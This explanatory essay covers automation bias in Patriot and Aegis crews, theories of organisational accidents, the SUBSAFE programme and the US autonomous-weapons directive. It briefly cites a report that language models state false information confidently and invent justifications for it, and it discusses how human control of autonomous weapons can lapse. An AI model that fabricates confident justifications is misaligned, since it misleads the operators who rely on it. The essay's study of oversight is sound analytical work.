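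In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning of the likely consequences. Twelve years later, a member of the Army's investigating team told him that he had predicted everything that happened in Iraq. Having written the warning beforehand counts in his favour, since experts often claim foresight only after an accident. Still, his account is personal, and he acknowledges that specialists like him are much better at predicting what kinds of error will occur than when or how often they will occur.

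After the shootdowns, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley answers that people are very bad at this and that training can only partly help.

An operator who controls a system by hand sees the result of each action, so mistakes show up quickly. Someone who monitors an automated system may do nothing for weeks, and cannot tell from an uneventful shift whether they were watching well. Long periods without trouble also encourage people to skip checks. When something does go wrong, the person monitoring is slower to notice than a manual operator would be, and must first work out what has been happening, which uses up much of the short time available to respond.

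Skills also fade. Airline pilots who rely heavily on automated flight controls can lose some of their ability to fly by hand, but they can switch the automation off to practise. Patriot crews have to judge the automated interception of ballistic missiles without being able to practise this way, because no one can perform the whole interception by hand.

Monitoring also takes more knowledge, although organisations often automate in the hope of managing with less. To intervene well, an operator must understand how the software produces its classifications and which conditions cause errors. Hawley thinks simulators help too little here because the extreme situations in which a person is most needed are difficult to recreate. Before 2003, Army training consisted largely of rote drills. Like the software, the crews who mastered these drills handled familiar situations well and others poorly. In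 his view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

Other monitoring jobs have similar problems. Abrams reported that missile crews could spend up to a year of a four-year tour underground, and that staff in communications centres often filed messages without reading them. Errors in round-the-clock industries rose between 3 and 5 a.m. Submarine crews worked an 18-hour cycle that the human body cannot adjust to, and suffered from insomnia and poor coordination. Better schedules and more varied duties would probably reduce these problems more than extra instruction would.

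None of this led Hawley to oppose automation. He thinks a large salvo of missiles would overwhelm operators who trust the system too little and interfere too much.

### What the Army changed

The Air Force, which directed Patriot operations, first responded to the F/A-18 shootdown by barring the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley notes that a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for a crew to get permission, so the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. Iraq happened to fire no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop. The Air Force still held this authority over firing when Hawley was writing in 2017.

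The Army's board of inquiry also recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not stopping the engagement after launch. Hawley considered this unfair, since the crews had done what their training and commanders had encouraged them to do.

The more lasting changes dealt with the crews' trust in the machine. The Army accepted that Patriot is sometimes wrong and increased oversight of decisions to fire. Instructors began to include incidents like those of 2003 in exercises and taught trainees to query the system for evidence for or against its classifications.

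Hawley thought these reforms fell well short. Training had not become much longer, and most of the changes were additions to an old curriculum. Soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became truly proficient. In tests of new software, crews kept making mistakes like those of 2003, especially when events departed from the script. That suggests they had learned to recognise the particular failures of 2003 better than they had learned to question the machine in general. (Whether some military organisations manage this better than the Patriot force did is a separate question, which a comparison with the Navy's Aegis crews helps to answer.)

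### West Point cadets and the public

Two linked experiments offer evidence on whether military education makes people less likely to follow a machine's mistakes. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn published the first in 2024, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. In the second, *What is Human in Judgment* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the first study who were aged 25 or under and had attended university.

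Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice trials with feedback, they saw ten aircraft for seven or ten seconds each. They gave an answer, usually received advice from what they believed was an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The experimenters sometimes described the adviser as extensively tested and sometimes as still being tested. They decided at random whether the advice was right.

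In the 2024 study, people with the least experience of AI leaned slightly towards rejecting its advice, those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the tendency levelled off among the most experienced. A short introductory course could therefore make some operators more trusting of AI without improving their judgement. But the study compared different people and did not follow anyone through a course. It also included few experts, since only 25 of the 9,000 participants correctly answered both questions testing their knowledge of AI.

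In the easier trials, where participants could see all the features they needed, members of the public followed wrong AI advice 9.0% of the time and cadets 3.9%. These percentages appear to include trials in which the AI was right. When Kahn and colleagues counted only trials with wrong advice and adjusted for several differences between the groups, the figures were about 18% for the public and 8% for cadets.

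They also report that the public and the cadets rejected correct advice about equally often (45.1% and 44.4% of the time), and treat this as a sign that the cadets were no less prone to algorithm aversion. This result is doubtful because the trials they counted don't seem to match their description, which includes only trials where the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. The 702 participants each did five easier trials, about 45% of them with AI advice. That makes about 1,580 trials with advice, and the published total is 1,592. The count therefore seems to cover nearly all of them, including those where the AI agreed with a participant's correct first answer and there was nothing to change.

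### Did training make the difference?

Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' education helps explain why they followed wrong advice less often, but acknowledge that they cannot prove this because the two groups also differed in other ways.

In the practice trials, the cadets answered 77% correctly and the public 52%, which is barely better than guessing between two possible answers. People who are guessing lose little by taking advice from a system that they believe has passed extensive tests, so some of what the experiment counts as automation bias may have been sensible. The difference between the groups remained after a statistical adjustment that included practice scores. But five practice trials are a rough measure of skill, so the adjustment may have removed only part of the effect of skill.

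The cadets' skill probably also gave them more opportunities to be led astray, which makes their low rate more impressive. Wrong advice contradicted participants whose first answer was right, while those who had already made the same mistake as the AI had no reason to switch.

Other differences are harder to adjust for. The cadets were volunteers, 45% of the 529 the course director invited, so they may have been unusually interested or conscientious. West Point had already selected them for ability and discipline. They took part in May 2025, while the public took part in 2022, before ChatGPT made AI errors familiar to millions of people. Kahn and colleagues argue that the average person's understanding had changed little, but offer no later survey of the public. The cadets also attended an American academy, while the comparison group came from nine countries.

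The cadets knew more about AI and had used it more, but these differences did not predict who followed wrong advice once the analysis controlled for group membership. This counts against a simple version of the training explanation. If West Point's teaching helped, it may have worked more through general habits of checking and deciding than through knowledge of AI.

More encouragingly, cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when they believed the adviser had undergone extensive testing, and 4.6% when they believed testing was still under way. The public barely distinguished between the two. The advice in this experiment was right or wrong at random, so the description of the adviser's testing did not predict the accuracy of the advice. In service, however, paying attention to test results would help an operator, provided the tests were good.

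Skitka's flight simulations give more direct evidence that instruction can help people resist wrong advice, because they compared students who differed mainly in what their instructors had told them. But the instruction did not reduce missed events, and the West Point experiment could not measure missed events because participants could change their answers only after receiving advice. A test of military training would have to randomly assign some cadets to a course, measure how often cadets follow wrong advice and how often they miss events, and repeat the measurements months later, when they may have forgotten the lesson.

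### Training for a machine that rarely fails

More reliable automation can make its users less careful. In a 2016 review quoted by Kahn and colleagues, Lyell and Coiera found that people made more automation-bias errors with aids that were consistently very accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. Consistency may therefore explain part of the effect, because people who sometimes see an aid perform poorly keep checking it.

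A more accurate machine can be safer overall even if its operators become complacent. Suppose an old system is wrong 10% of the time and its operators catch 80% of the errors, leaving 2% of outputs wrong. A new system is wrong only 1% of the time, but its complacent operators catch just 30% of the errors, leaving 0.7% of outputs wrong. An organisation that still expects operators to catch 80% of errors will put that figure at 0.2%, and so think the new system is more than three times as safe as it is.

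Telling operators that the machine is fallible is unlikely to be enough when they see it work correctly every day. At the Patriot's 2003 error rate, a crew might serve for years before seeing a serious misclassification, but an instructor could stage one in a simulator every week. Hawley recommends this kind of practice with difficult cases, so that operators learn when to trust the system and when to look more closely.

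Staged failures have drawbacks. Instructors can only stage failures they have thought of, and crews that know an exercise will contain a fault will look harder than they would on an ordinary shift. If one drill in five contains a false missile, a crew may come to expect them far more often than they occur, and hesitate when a real one appears. Exercises therefore need to include simulated attacks that look false as well as convincing false alarms. Instructors should grade crews on what they checked before deciding, as well as on whether they fired.

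## Whether disciplined organisations can prevent accidents

Missile crews, warning officers and ships' captains have caught some serious errors and missed others. One school of researchers who study organisations holds that good practices can keep accidents in dangerous systems extremely rare, while the other holds that some systems will eventually fail no matter who runs them.

### Perrow's normal accidents

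The sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) defines the two system properties on which the theory rests. Interactive complexity is the potential for parts to affect each other in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot see or quickly understand. Tight coupling means a change in one part rapidly affects others, which leaves little slack to absorb a fault.

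The submarine USS Thresher had both properties. It sank on 10 April 1963 during a deep test dive off New England, killing all 129 people on board. The exact cause is unknown, but *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003) gave Congress the Navy's best reconstruction. A pipe joint probably failed and flooded the engine room. Salt spray short-circuited electrical equipment, the reactor shut down and the submarine lost propulsion. The crew tried to empty the ballast tanks with compressed air, but moisture in the air apparently froze and blocked the pipes. In this account, a leaky joint and damp air, two minor and unrelated faults, combined at that depth to leave the crew no way to surface.

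Perrow thought no form of management could suit a system that is both complex and tightly coupled. As *Machine Failing* explains, tight coupling calls for central control, because small mishaps escalate quickly, while complexity calls for decisions by local people who understand the equipment. Perrow, like Sagan after him, also distrusted added safety devices. In 1966 a piece of zirconium installed as a safety feature in a Michigan reactor broke off, blocked the coolant and caused a partial meltdown. Perrow concluded that nobody should build a system with both properties if an accident would be catastrophic.

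The loss of Thresher was probably less inevitable than this theory implies. During the submarine's last overhaul, inspectors tested 145 of its roughly 3,000 brazed joints, as many as they could without delaying the ship. About 14% were substandard, which suggests that more than 400 joints across the submarine were bad. The Navy sent it to sea despite this warning. Dulac and colleagues argue more generally that engineers can simplify a design, loosen the links between its parts or remove a hazard altogether, all without adding complexity.

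### Practices on aircraft carriers

Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, studied flight operations on the carriers USS Carl Vinson and USS Enterprise. They expected a carrier to be a poor place for safety. Its crew is young and almost entirely replaced every 40 months, and its flight deck is crowded with fuel, bombs and running engines. They attributed the good results to several practices:

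- Almost everyone on board teaches one job while learning another, so training never stops.
- Even the lowest-ranking sailor on the flight deck has a duty to halt operations on seeing a danger, and faces no penalty for being wrong.
- As many as a dozen people listen to the same voice circuit during a landing and react to anything that departs from the routine.
- Units normally work below capacity, and many officers know several jobs, so one group can take over from another.
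- Crews adopt new methods only after some unit has shown that they work. In 1987 operators of sophisticated radars still logged data with grease pencils.
- Written procedures record past errors, and sailors who move between ships pass on stories of what went wrong.

The high-reliability school answers Perrow's dilemma with the example of the Navy, which keeps a strict hierarchy but, while aircraft are landing, gives authority to whoever sees a problem.

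The best figures concern the cables that stop jets landing on aircraft carriers. Separate teams set by hand the four engines that brake the cables, adjusting them for each aircraft's weight and speed. By April 1987 Enterprise had recorded 250,000 landings, or about a million settings, without losing an aircraft to a reported error. Experienced sailors recalled six or seven serious errors across the whole fleet in twenty years. Relying partly on these recollections, Rochlin and colleagues estimated the rate at one serious error per million settings. This is an impressive rate, equal to one serious error in every 25 to 31 deployments, at four settings per landing and 8,000 to 10,000 landings per deployment.

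Dulac and colleagues reply that carriers are neither very complex nor tightly coupled in Perrow's sense. A pilot who cannot land can circle or divert, and the original researchers were aboard in peacetime, when a captain could cancel flying in bad weather. They add that carrier landings have a higher accident rate than many other dangerous activities. *Organizing for Reliability* notes that the original studies covered subunits, such as flight operations, which may not represent the whole organisation.

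The sailor's power to stop a landing is also hard to copy in air defence, because stopping a landing is nearly always safe, while holding fire may let an attack through.

Rochlin and colleagues acknowledged how fragile the practices were. When budget savings cut two weeks from one carrier's preparation, the risks to its crew and equipment rose visibly. They also warned that the Navy, as a "can-do" organisation, was reluctant to admit it was unready. The lack of joint training before the Gettysburg shootdown suggests that the warning still applies.

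### Sagan's test in the nuclear archives

Scott Sagan compared the two theories in his 1993 book *The Limits of Safety*, using the US nuclear force as his case. The force had never had an accidental nuclear explosion or started an accidental war, but either good management or good luck could explain that, so he looked for close calls. High-reliability theory predicted that there would be few, that backups would contain them, and that commanders would learn from each. Normal accident theory predicted that there would be many, that safety measures themselves would cause some of them, and that organisations would conceal them or explain them away.

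Sagan found a history of close calls in formerly classified archives. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at what turned out to be a bear climbing the fence and set off a sabotage alarm at bases across the region. The wrong alarm rang at Volk Field in Wisconsin, and pilots prepared to take off in nuclear-armed fighters until someone drove onto the runway to stop them.

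The crash of a B-52 near Thule, Greenland, in January 1968 was a better test of the theories because the bomber was a backup. It was circling over the base's missile warning radar so that, if communications with the radar failed, its crew could report whether the base was still there. After a fire on board, the aircraft crashed with four hydrogen bombs. Their conventional explosives went off and scattered radioactive material, but there was no nuclear explosion. A nuclear explosion near the base could have cut commanders off from both the radar and the bomber while sensors detected the blast, which is what they would have expected to see in a Soviet attack.

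Sagan also found that commanders had often played down incidents or blamed individual operators, which made the incidents hard to learn from. He concluded that the evidence fitted normal accident theory better. Perrow praised the book. La Porte replied in a 1994 article, "A Strawman Speaks Up", that his group had described how some organisations achieve good records and had never claimed that their practices rule out accidents.

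La Porte's reply is fair, but a theory that predicts only fewer accidents is much harder to test. The close calls can also support either side, since in each one an error occurred and something stopped it. Sagan's archives show that errors were more common than the public knew, but not how many of them would have ended in disaster if events had gone slightly differently.

### SUBSAFE

The US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, is probably the strongest evidence that disciplined organisations can prevent accidents. The Navy created it less than two months after the submarine Thresher sank. SUBSAFE is meant only to keep water out of a submarine and to get the submarine back to the surface if water comes in. Other programmes deal with fires, weapons and the reactor.

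SUBSAFE's central rule is that certification depends on written evidence. Workers record the materials, welds and tests for every part the programme covers, and sign for their work. If the records are missing, the Navy will not certify the submarine, however good the work was. When anyone opens a certified system for repairs, a formal process tracks the job until the system again meets the full standard.

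Authority is split between three independent offices. One runs the submarine's construction or overhaul and is responsible for cost and schedule, another sets the technical standards, and the third audits safety. Any of them can halt certification, so a manager who is behind schedule cannot waive a standard alone. Auditors inspect individual submarines, the shipyards, the fleet and the Navy's headquarters. In annual training, staff listen to a recording of a submarine's hull collapsing.

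*Evaluation of the U.S. Navy's Submarine Safety Quality Assurance Maintenance* (2026), an outside review by the Pentagon's inspector general, examined three submarines and judged the oversight effective. In June 2023, for example, a squadron rated the SUBSAFE programme on USS New Hampshire below standard and listed six deficiencies, which the crew corrected by the deadlines. Headquarters audits in 2024 and 2025 produced 15 recommendations, and by April 2026 only one, about poorly kept records, remained open. However, the inspectors relied heavily on the Navy's own paperwork.

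Sullivan counts 16 submarines that the US Navy lost outside combat between 1915 and 1963, or one every three years. At that rate, the Navy would have lost about 21 more by 2026. It has lost one, USS Scorpion, in 1968, with 99 men. Scorpion was not SUBSAFE-certified, and the Navy has never lost a certified submarine. Cox (2018), in *U.S. Navy Non-Combat Submarine Losses and Major Accidents*, cautions that such totals depend on what counts as a loss, but the contrast holds under any reasonable count.

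Some of this improvement would have happened anyway, because early submarines were far more dangerous than later ones. Between 1946 and 1963 the Navy lost three: Cochino after a fire, Stickleback after a collision, and Thresher. At that rate it would have lost about ten more by now, so safety clearly improved after 1963. But only Thresher sank from the kind of defect that SUBSAFE was built to prevent, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement is due to the programme. Accidents that submarines survive also count as evidence. In 2005 USS San Francisco hit an undersea mountain at high speed, and although one sailor died, the submarine surfaced and returned to port.

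The programme has had lapses. Reviews in the mid-1980s found that past success had made people complacent and that staff had begun to treat standards as goals rather than requirements. The Navy discovered this because it had ordered a review of its own programme and set up an independent audit office in 1985.

In a worse failure, the metallurgy director of a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, falsified strength and toughness results for steel over 32 years, according to the Department of Justice's *Former lab director sentenced to prison for falsifying results of steel testing* (2022). The false results covered more than 240 batches, about half of the steel the foundry cast for the Navy, and affected 30 submarines. They went unnoticed until 2017, when a laboratory employee found altered test cards. This was a common-cause failure, because every later check of the paperwork relied on the same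 cards. The Navy has spent nearly $14 million assessing the steel and is still monitoring some parts.

### Aegis and Patriot compared

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares the US Navy's Aegis with the US Army's Patriot. The two systems have similar automatic modes, so differences in how crews use them are evidence about the organisations.

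Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, and rote drills reinforced the crews' trust in it. The Navy favoured human decisions. Several qualified sailors take part in identifying an aircraft, and they can do this manually even when Aegis is in an automatic mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warned crews that the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft might well be faulty.

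Kahn and colleagues conclude that an organisation can instil automation bias in its crews or train them against it, but that neither approach prevents every accident. Patriot crews trusted a wrong classification in 2003, while the crew of the Vincennes overlooked correct data in 1988. The Navy's scepticism about its equipment did not always lead to caution. Its 1991 manual told crews that they must assume a contact was an enemy if time was short and they got no correct reply to an identification query.

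The comparison supports the claim that training and doctrine matter, but it cannot show that the Navy's approach is safer. Ships have larger crews than Patriot batteries, the two services faced different threats in different airspace, and there are very few accidents to compare. The Gettysburg crew relied too heavily on its equipment a month after the report appeared, which shows that a sceptical doctrine does not always prevent overreliance.

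### Two Black Hawks over Iraq

Experienced people and several layers of checks were also in place on 14 April 1994, when two US F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. The fighters were enforcing a no-fly zone, and the helicopters were carrying officers and officials from the mission that protected Iraq's Kurds. An AWACS aircraft, a flying radar and control centre, was responsible for controlling both the fighters and the helicopters.

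The checks failed one after another. The daily flight order gave no details of the helicopters' journey, and the AWACS controllers did not tell the fighter pilots about it, according to The National Interest's *Tragedy*. The helicopter and fighter crews were on different radio frequencies and could not hear each other. The helicopters were transmitting an identification code for flights outside Iraq because their crews did not know that a different code applied inside.

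The rules also required the pilots to identify a target by eye. The lead pilot flew past the Black Hawks at high speed and mistook them for Iraqi Hind helicopters. External fuel tanks had changed the Black Hawks' outline. When he asked his wingman to confirm, the wingman replied only that he saw two aircraft. The lead pilot took this as agreement, and each pilot shot down one helicopter.

In his book *Friendly Fire*, Scott Snook, an Army officer who had been a victim of friendly fire, attributed the accident to what he called practical drift, the slow separation of daily practice from written procedure. The rules said that no aircraft should enter the zone until fighters had searched it. Army helicopters had come to fly in earlier because their work required it, and controllers had come to regard the helicopters as somebody else's responsibility. The fighter pilots still believed they were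 the first to arrive. Each unit had adapted sensibly to its own job while assuming that everyone else followed the original rules.

Experience does little to correct drift, because most shortcuts do no harm on most days. Suppose a shortcut leads to disaster on 1 day in 10,000. A unit that takes it every day for 1,000 days has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing go wrong, and will probably conclude that the shortcut is safe.

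Snook's account complicates the high-reliability school's view that experienced staff's freedom to depart from procedure is a strength. On a carrier, many people on a shared circuit hear the departure and can object, but over Iraq the units that needed to know about each other's habits were on separate frequencies. The case does not fully support Perrow either, since a shared frequency would probably have prevented the accident. Punishing individuals would have done less to prevent it. According to GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1998), the Air Force tried one officer, who was acquitted, and sent letters of reprimand, admonition or counselling to ten others.

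### Whether military AI meets the same conditions

Kahn and colleagues recommend applying high-reliability practices to the front-line use of AI. Such practices worked for the carriers and SUBSAFE because of several advantages, some of which AI systems lack.

These organisations understood their technology well. Dulac and colleagues quote high-reliability researchers who said that people in them "know almost everything technical about what they are doing". Few officers could say this about a large neural network. The technology also changed slowly. Aircraft carriers went through only a few major changes in nearly 75 years, the greatest being the jet engine. SUBSAFE has absorbed new technology, including computer-controlled steering, but one class of submarine at a time. AI developers often replace their leading models within months, before a crew could learn the old model's faults.

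Experience will also be scarce. Enterprise could practise landings 250,000 times under nearly real conditions, but nobody can rehearse a major war that way. CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making* (2026) warns that combat data are limited, and that language models can state false information confidently and invent justifications for it. An armed force could use an AI system in exercises for years and still know little about how it would behave against an enemy trying to deceive it.

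Honest reporting depends more on people than on technology, so armed forces could also use it for AI, but they would have to include the companies that write the software. Jeffrey Ding argues in *Machine Failing* that both theories start too late because they look at a system only after it has entered service. In 1991 an Iraqi Scud missile killed 28 US soldiers at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, after a Patriot battery failed to intercept it because of a software timing error that grew worse the longer the computer ran. Specialists knew of the error and had written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the system so long without restarting it. Better contact between the crews and the programmers would probably have corrected that assumption.

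Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) similarly argues that brittleness and opacity are design problems, and that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in service. Ding is more hopeful about later changes. In his account of the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, a team reduced the safety risks by repeatedly revising its software in response to users. Two of the conditions for success therefore conflict, because faults need quick correction but crews need a machine to stay the same long enough for them to learn it.

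Spare capacity is expensive, and even the submarine force has too little. Sullivan told Congress in 2003 that staff cuts made him worry about future oversight. GAO's *The Navy's Attack Submarines Have Costly Maintenance Challenges* (2026) reports that the Navy has lost thousands of days of submarine use to maintenance delays in a decade. In peacetime, the Navy can at least keep an unsafe submarine in port. Armed forces buy AI largely to act faster or with fewer people, so they will be tempted to use up any time and staff it saves instead of reserving them for checking. The temptation will be strongest in a war, when withdrawing a doubtful system could also lead to deaths.

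## Official rules for autonomous weapons and military AI

In the United States, the main written rule for keeping doubtful weapons out of service is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires double verification, command oversight and training for new weapons. But it is an internal order, so the department can rewrite it without asking Congress.

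The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons from design to use in combat. It excludes mines, cyber operations, unarmed vehicles and any system that is not itself a weapon. The last exclusion matters more than it did in 2012. Software such as Maven, which proposes targets but leaves the strike to people, falls outside the directive unless officials decide to treat it as part of a weapon.

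### Appropriate levels of human judgment

Designers must make sure that the people who command and operate these weapons can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to decisions about using force. This requirement preserves command oversight, but the phrase has no formal definition. Just Security cites a 2016 statement in which US diplomats said the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of judgment depends on where and how a weapon operates. Some flexibility is reasonable, since a ship's crew may have seconds to stop a missile, while a drone operator watching a parked launcher may have an hour. But without a definition, it is hard to show that a weapon fails the standard, and the officials who apply the standard also decide what it means.

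The clause does not require a human in the loop. A commander can exercise judgment once, by choosing an area, a period and a type of target, and then let the weapon attack without further approval, much as an Aegis captain does with preset rules. In June 2026 a defence official told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that a human operator has always been in the loop under the directive. That contradicts the directive's wording, which defines weapons that fire without further human input and sets out how to approve them. The official may have meant current practice. Just Security found no reports that the United States has deployed offensive weapons of this kind, but also no direct Pentagon statement that it hasn't.

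The directive also addresses the always/never dilemma by requiring designers to minimise failures, which it defines as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission. It expressly rejects seeking the lowest possible risk by never firing. It states more openly than most safety rules that some risk is acceptable, but it gives no figure and leaves the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee the setting of thresholds.

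### Tests, displays and training

Weapons must be tested realistically against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. Testers must look for unexpected behaviour and confirm that engineers can reprogram the software quickly. This amounts to double verification of the machine itself, because the service that buys a weapon tests it and, for major programmes, a separate Pentagon office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, approves the test plans and judges the results. SUBSAFE divides authority in a similar way. However, the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the testing office's funding by two-thirds.

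The rules on displays address faults that have killed people. The screen must distinguish the operator's actions from the system's, show the system's status, and give trained operators clear procedures for switching functions on and off. A good status display might have warned the Patriot director in April 2003 that the software was in automatic mode, or the new watch on USS Gettysburg that the identification equipment was faulty.

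Relevant personnel must also be able to audit and explain the technology and data that a weapon uses. Read strictly, this requirement would exclude most large neural networks, because engineers cannot fully explain their outputs, but under a looser reading a log of what the system detected and did would be enough.

The directive's training clause covers the third safeguard, trained personnel. Each service must certify that its operators have learned the system's capabilities, doctrine and procedures. It must also review the training periodically, so that operators and commanders understand what the weapon's autonomy can and cannot do when an enemy is interfering with it. Such a rule would have helped the Patriot crews of 2003. But the directive sets no minimum hours, pass mark or interval for refresher courses, and it does not mention automation bias.

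### Two reviews by senior officials

Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development begins, and a second approval from three senior officials before they are fielded (made available for operational use).

| | Before development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | Under secretary for policy, under secretary for research and engineering, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretary for policy, under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
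| Human judgment | The design allows for it | Demonstrations have shown that the weapon, its displays and its training allow for it |
| Testing | Plans are ready | Tests have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions and shown that engineers can correct it quickly |
| Monitoring | No requirement | Staff watch for changes in surroundings, data or use that could cause failures |
| Law | Preliminary legal review | Full legal review |

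A weapon that has already passed review needs a new one if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially. For software that changes every few weeks, how often the weapon is reviewed again depends heavily on who decides which changes are substantial.

This is the directive's closest equivalent to two-person control, since each of the three officials can refuse. But they are less independent than they look, because they share a working group created by the 2023 revision to support them. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official in charge of the policy, told Breaking Defense (2023) that the group would "put the paper package together" for the review. If the package leaves out a fault, all three officials are likely to miss it, just as every check on the Navy's submarine steel missed the falsified test results. However, the group includes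 lawyers, testers and AI specialists, who may catch faults that the weapon's developers overlooked or preferred not to mention.

### Weapons that skip the senior review

The directive exempts four groups of weapons:

- Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.
- Weapons that defend bases, or ships and vehicles with people on board, against sudden or massed attacks. An operator must supervise them, and they must aim at equipment and not at people.
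- Weapons that defend unmanned vehicles and vessels, under the same two conditions.
- Weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against equipment.

Exempt weapons must still meet the rules on testing, displays and training. Officials must document the reason for the exemption before development and again before fielding.

The second group covers Aegis and Patriot in their usual defensive role. A new system of this kind would therefore not need the senior review, even though such systems have shot down an airliner and several friendly jets. The speed of incoming missiles is a good reason to have an automatic mode, but not to skip a review that takes place years before anyone fires.

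The 2023 revision widened the directive's exemptions from senior approval, including a new one for unmanned vehicles. In Breaking Defense, Zachary Kallenborn, a policy researcher at George Mason University, described a hypothetical robot dog that carries supplies and has an autonomous cannon to protect itself. If it wandered near enemy tanks, it could open fire. The system would never have needed senior approval, because the directive counts this as defence and tanks as equipment, even though they have people inside.

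The revision also allows a supervised defensive weapon to be located away from the base it protects. Breaking Defense takes this to mean that the weapon may keep firing if the network fails and its distant operator can no longer see or stop it. The text does not clearly support that reading, because it defines a supervised weapon as one that lets operators step in before the damage becomes unacceptable. But it does not specify what such a weapon must do when the link breaks.

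For semi-autonomous weapons, the difficulty is deciding what counts as a "specific target group". A particular formation of enemy tanks qualifies, but a type of tank does not. Just Security describes a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a formation that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the swarm hunts them down one by one, it is unclear whether it is still attacking the group its operator selected or choosing targets itself.

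Any of the officials who conduct the reviews can ask the deputy defence secretary to waive them in cases of "urgent military need". The waiver replaces three approvals with one, but it applies only to the senior reviews, so the ordinary requirements for testing, training and legal review remain. The directive does not define urgency, and in a long war almost any new weapon could seem urgent. It also does not set a date on which a waiver expires.

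### How often officials have used the review

No weapon seems to have undergone the senior review in about the first ten years of the rules. In March 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said the department had not yet required the review for any weapon. Before the 2023 revision, Horowitz confirmed that this was still true, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*.

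Since the revision, the Pentagon has declined to discuss particular weapons. A senior official told reporters in August 2023 that the department had "started that process" of review, but that the details were classified. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that the Pentagon would not explain its silence. The public therefore doesn't know how many weapons officials have approved, rejected or excused by waiver.

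Several things could explain why no weapon went through the review in the first decade. Breaking Defense suggests that either no weapon combined enough autonomy with enough lethality, or the deputy secretary waived the review for those that did. The exemptions are broad, and the most advanced projects, such as the Air Force's robotic wingmen for fighter pilots, were still experiments, which the review does not cover. Paul Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security in Washington, adds that the 2012 version didn't explain how to start a review. Some services may also have avoided designs that would need one. If so, the requirement influenced weapons even though no review took place, but outsiders can't check this.

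Critics and supporters of the directive's 2023 revision largely agree about what it does. Human Rights Watch (2023) called it an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association thought that commanders and project managers would treat clearer procedures as permission to proceed. Horowitz acknowledged that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon. It specifies what questions officials must ask about a weapon and who must answer them, but leaves officials free to approve almost anything.

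### The revision that Trump ordered

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, ordering an update of the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, and it is unclear whether officials have finished one. Some changes may never become public, because the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) also called for a classified annex.

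The administration argues that earlier governments imposed "undue bureaucracy" that slowed the adoption of AI and left the armed forces dependent on single suppliers, while rivals were fielding autonomous systems with little regard for human oversight. The memorandum directs agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. But it also requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable, keeps commanders accountable, and orders a training curriculum and standard test methods within 120 days. It does not name any safeguard that the Pentagon should drop. The memorandum does not rank speed and control, and the dispute is over what will happen when they conflict.

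Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona and former Marine, objected within a week. Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a hasty rewrite could lead to more friendly fire and civilian deaths. He also warned that US forces depend on bases and overflight rights in other countries and could lose that access after an accident there. An enemy might trick a poorly tested weapon into causing an accident to bring this about. Gallego asked Hegseth six questions, including whether allies had received briefings on autonomous weapons in their territory, and requested answers by 26 June. He had received no reply when he spoke to NOTUS the following week.

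Gallego is right that tests are easy to cut when a deadline is short. Slow procedures don't guarantee safety either. Patriot had been in service for almost 20 years when it shot down two friendly jets in 2003. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator from South Dakota, told NOTUS that any policy on this technology could be out of date in six months. That supports the annual reviews the memorandum also requires, though they would give officials a regular opportunity to loosen the rules. Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision, is less worried than Gallego because he expects the armed forces to insist on reliable weapons, but he still wants Congress to write into law the human role in decisions to use force.

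### The Senate committee's draft law

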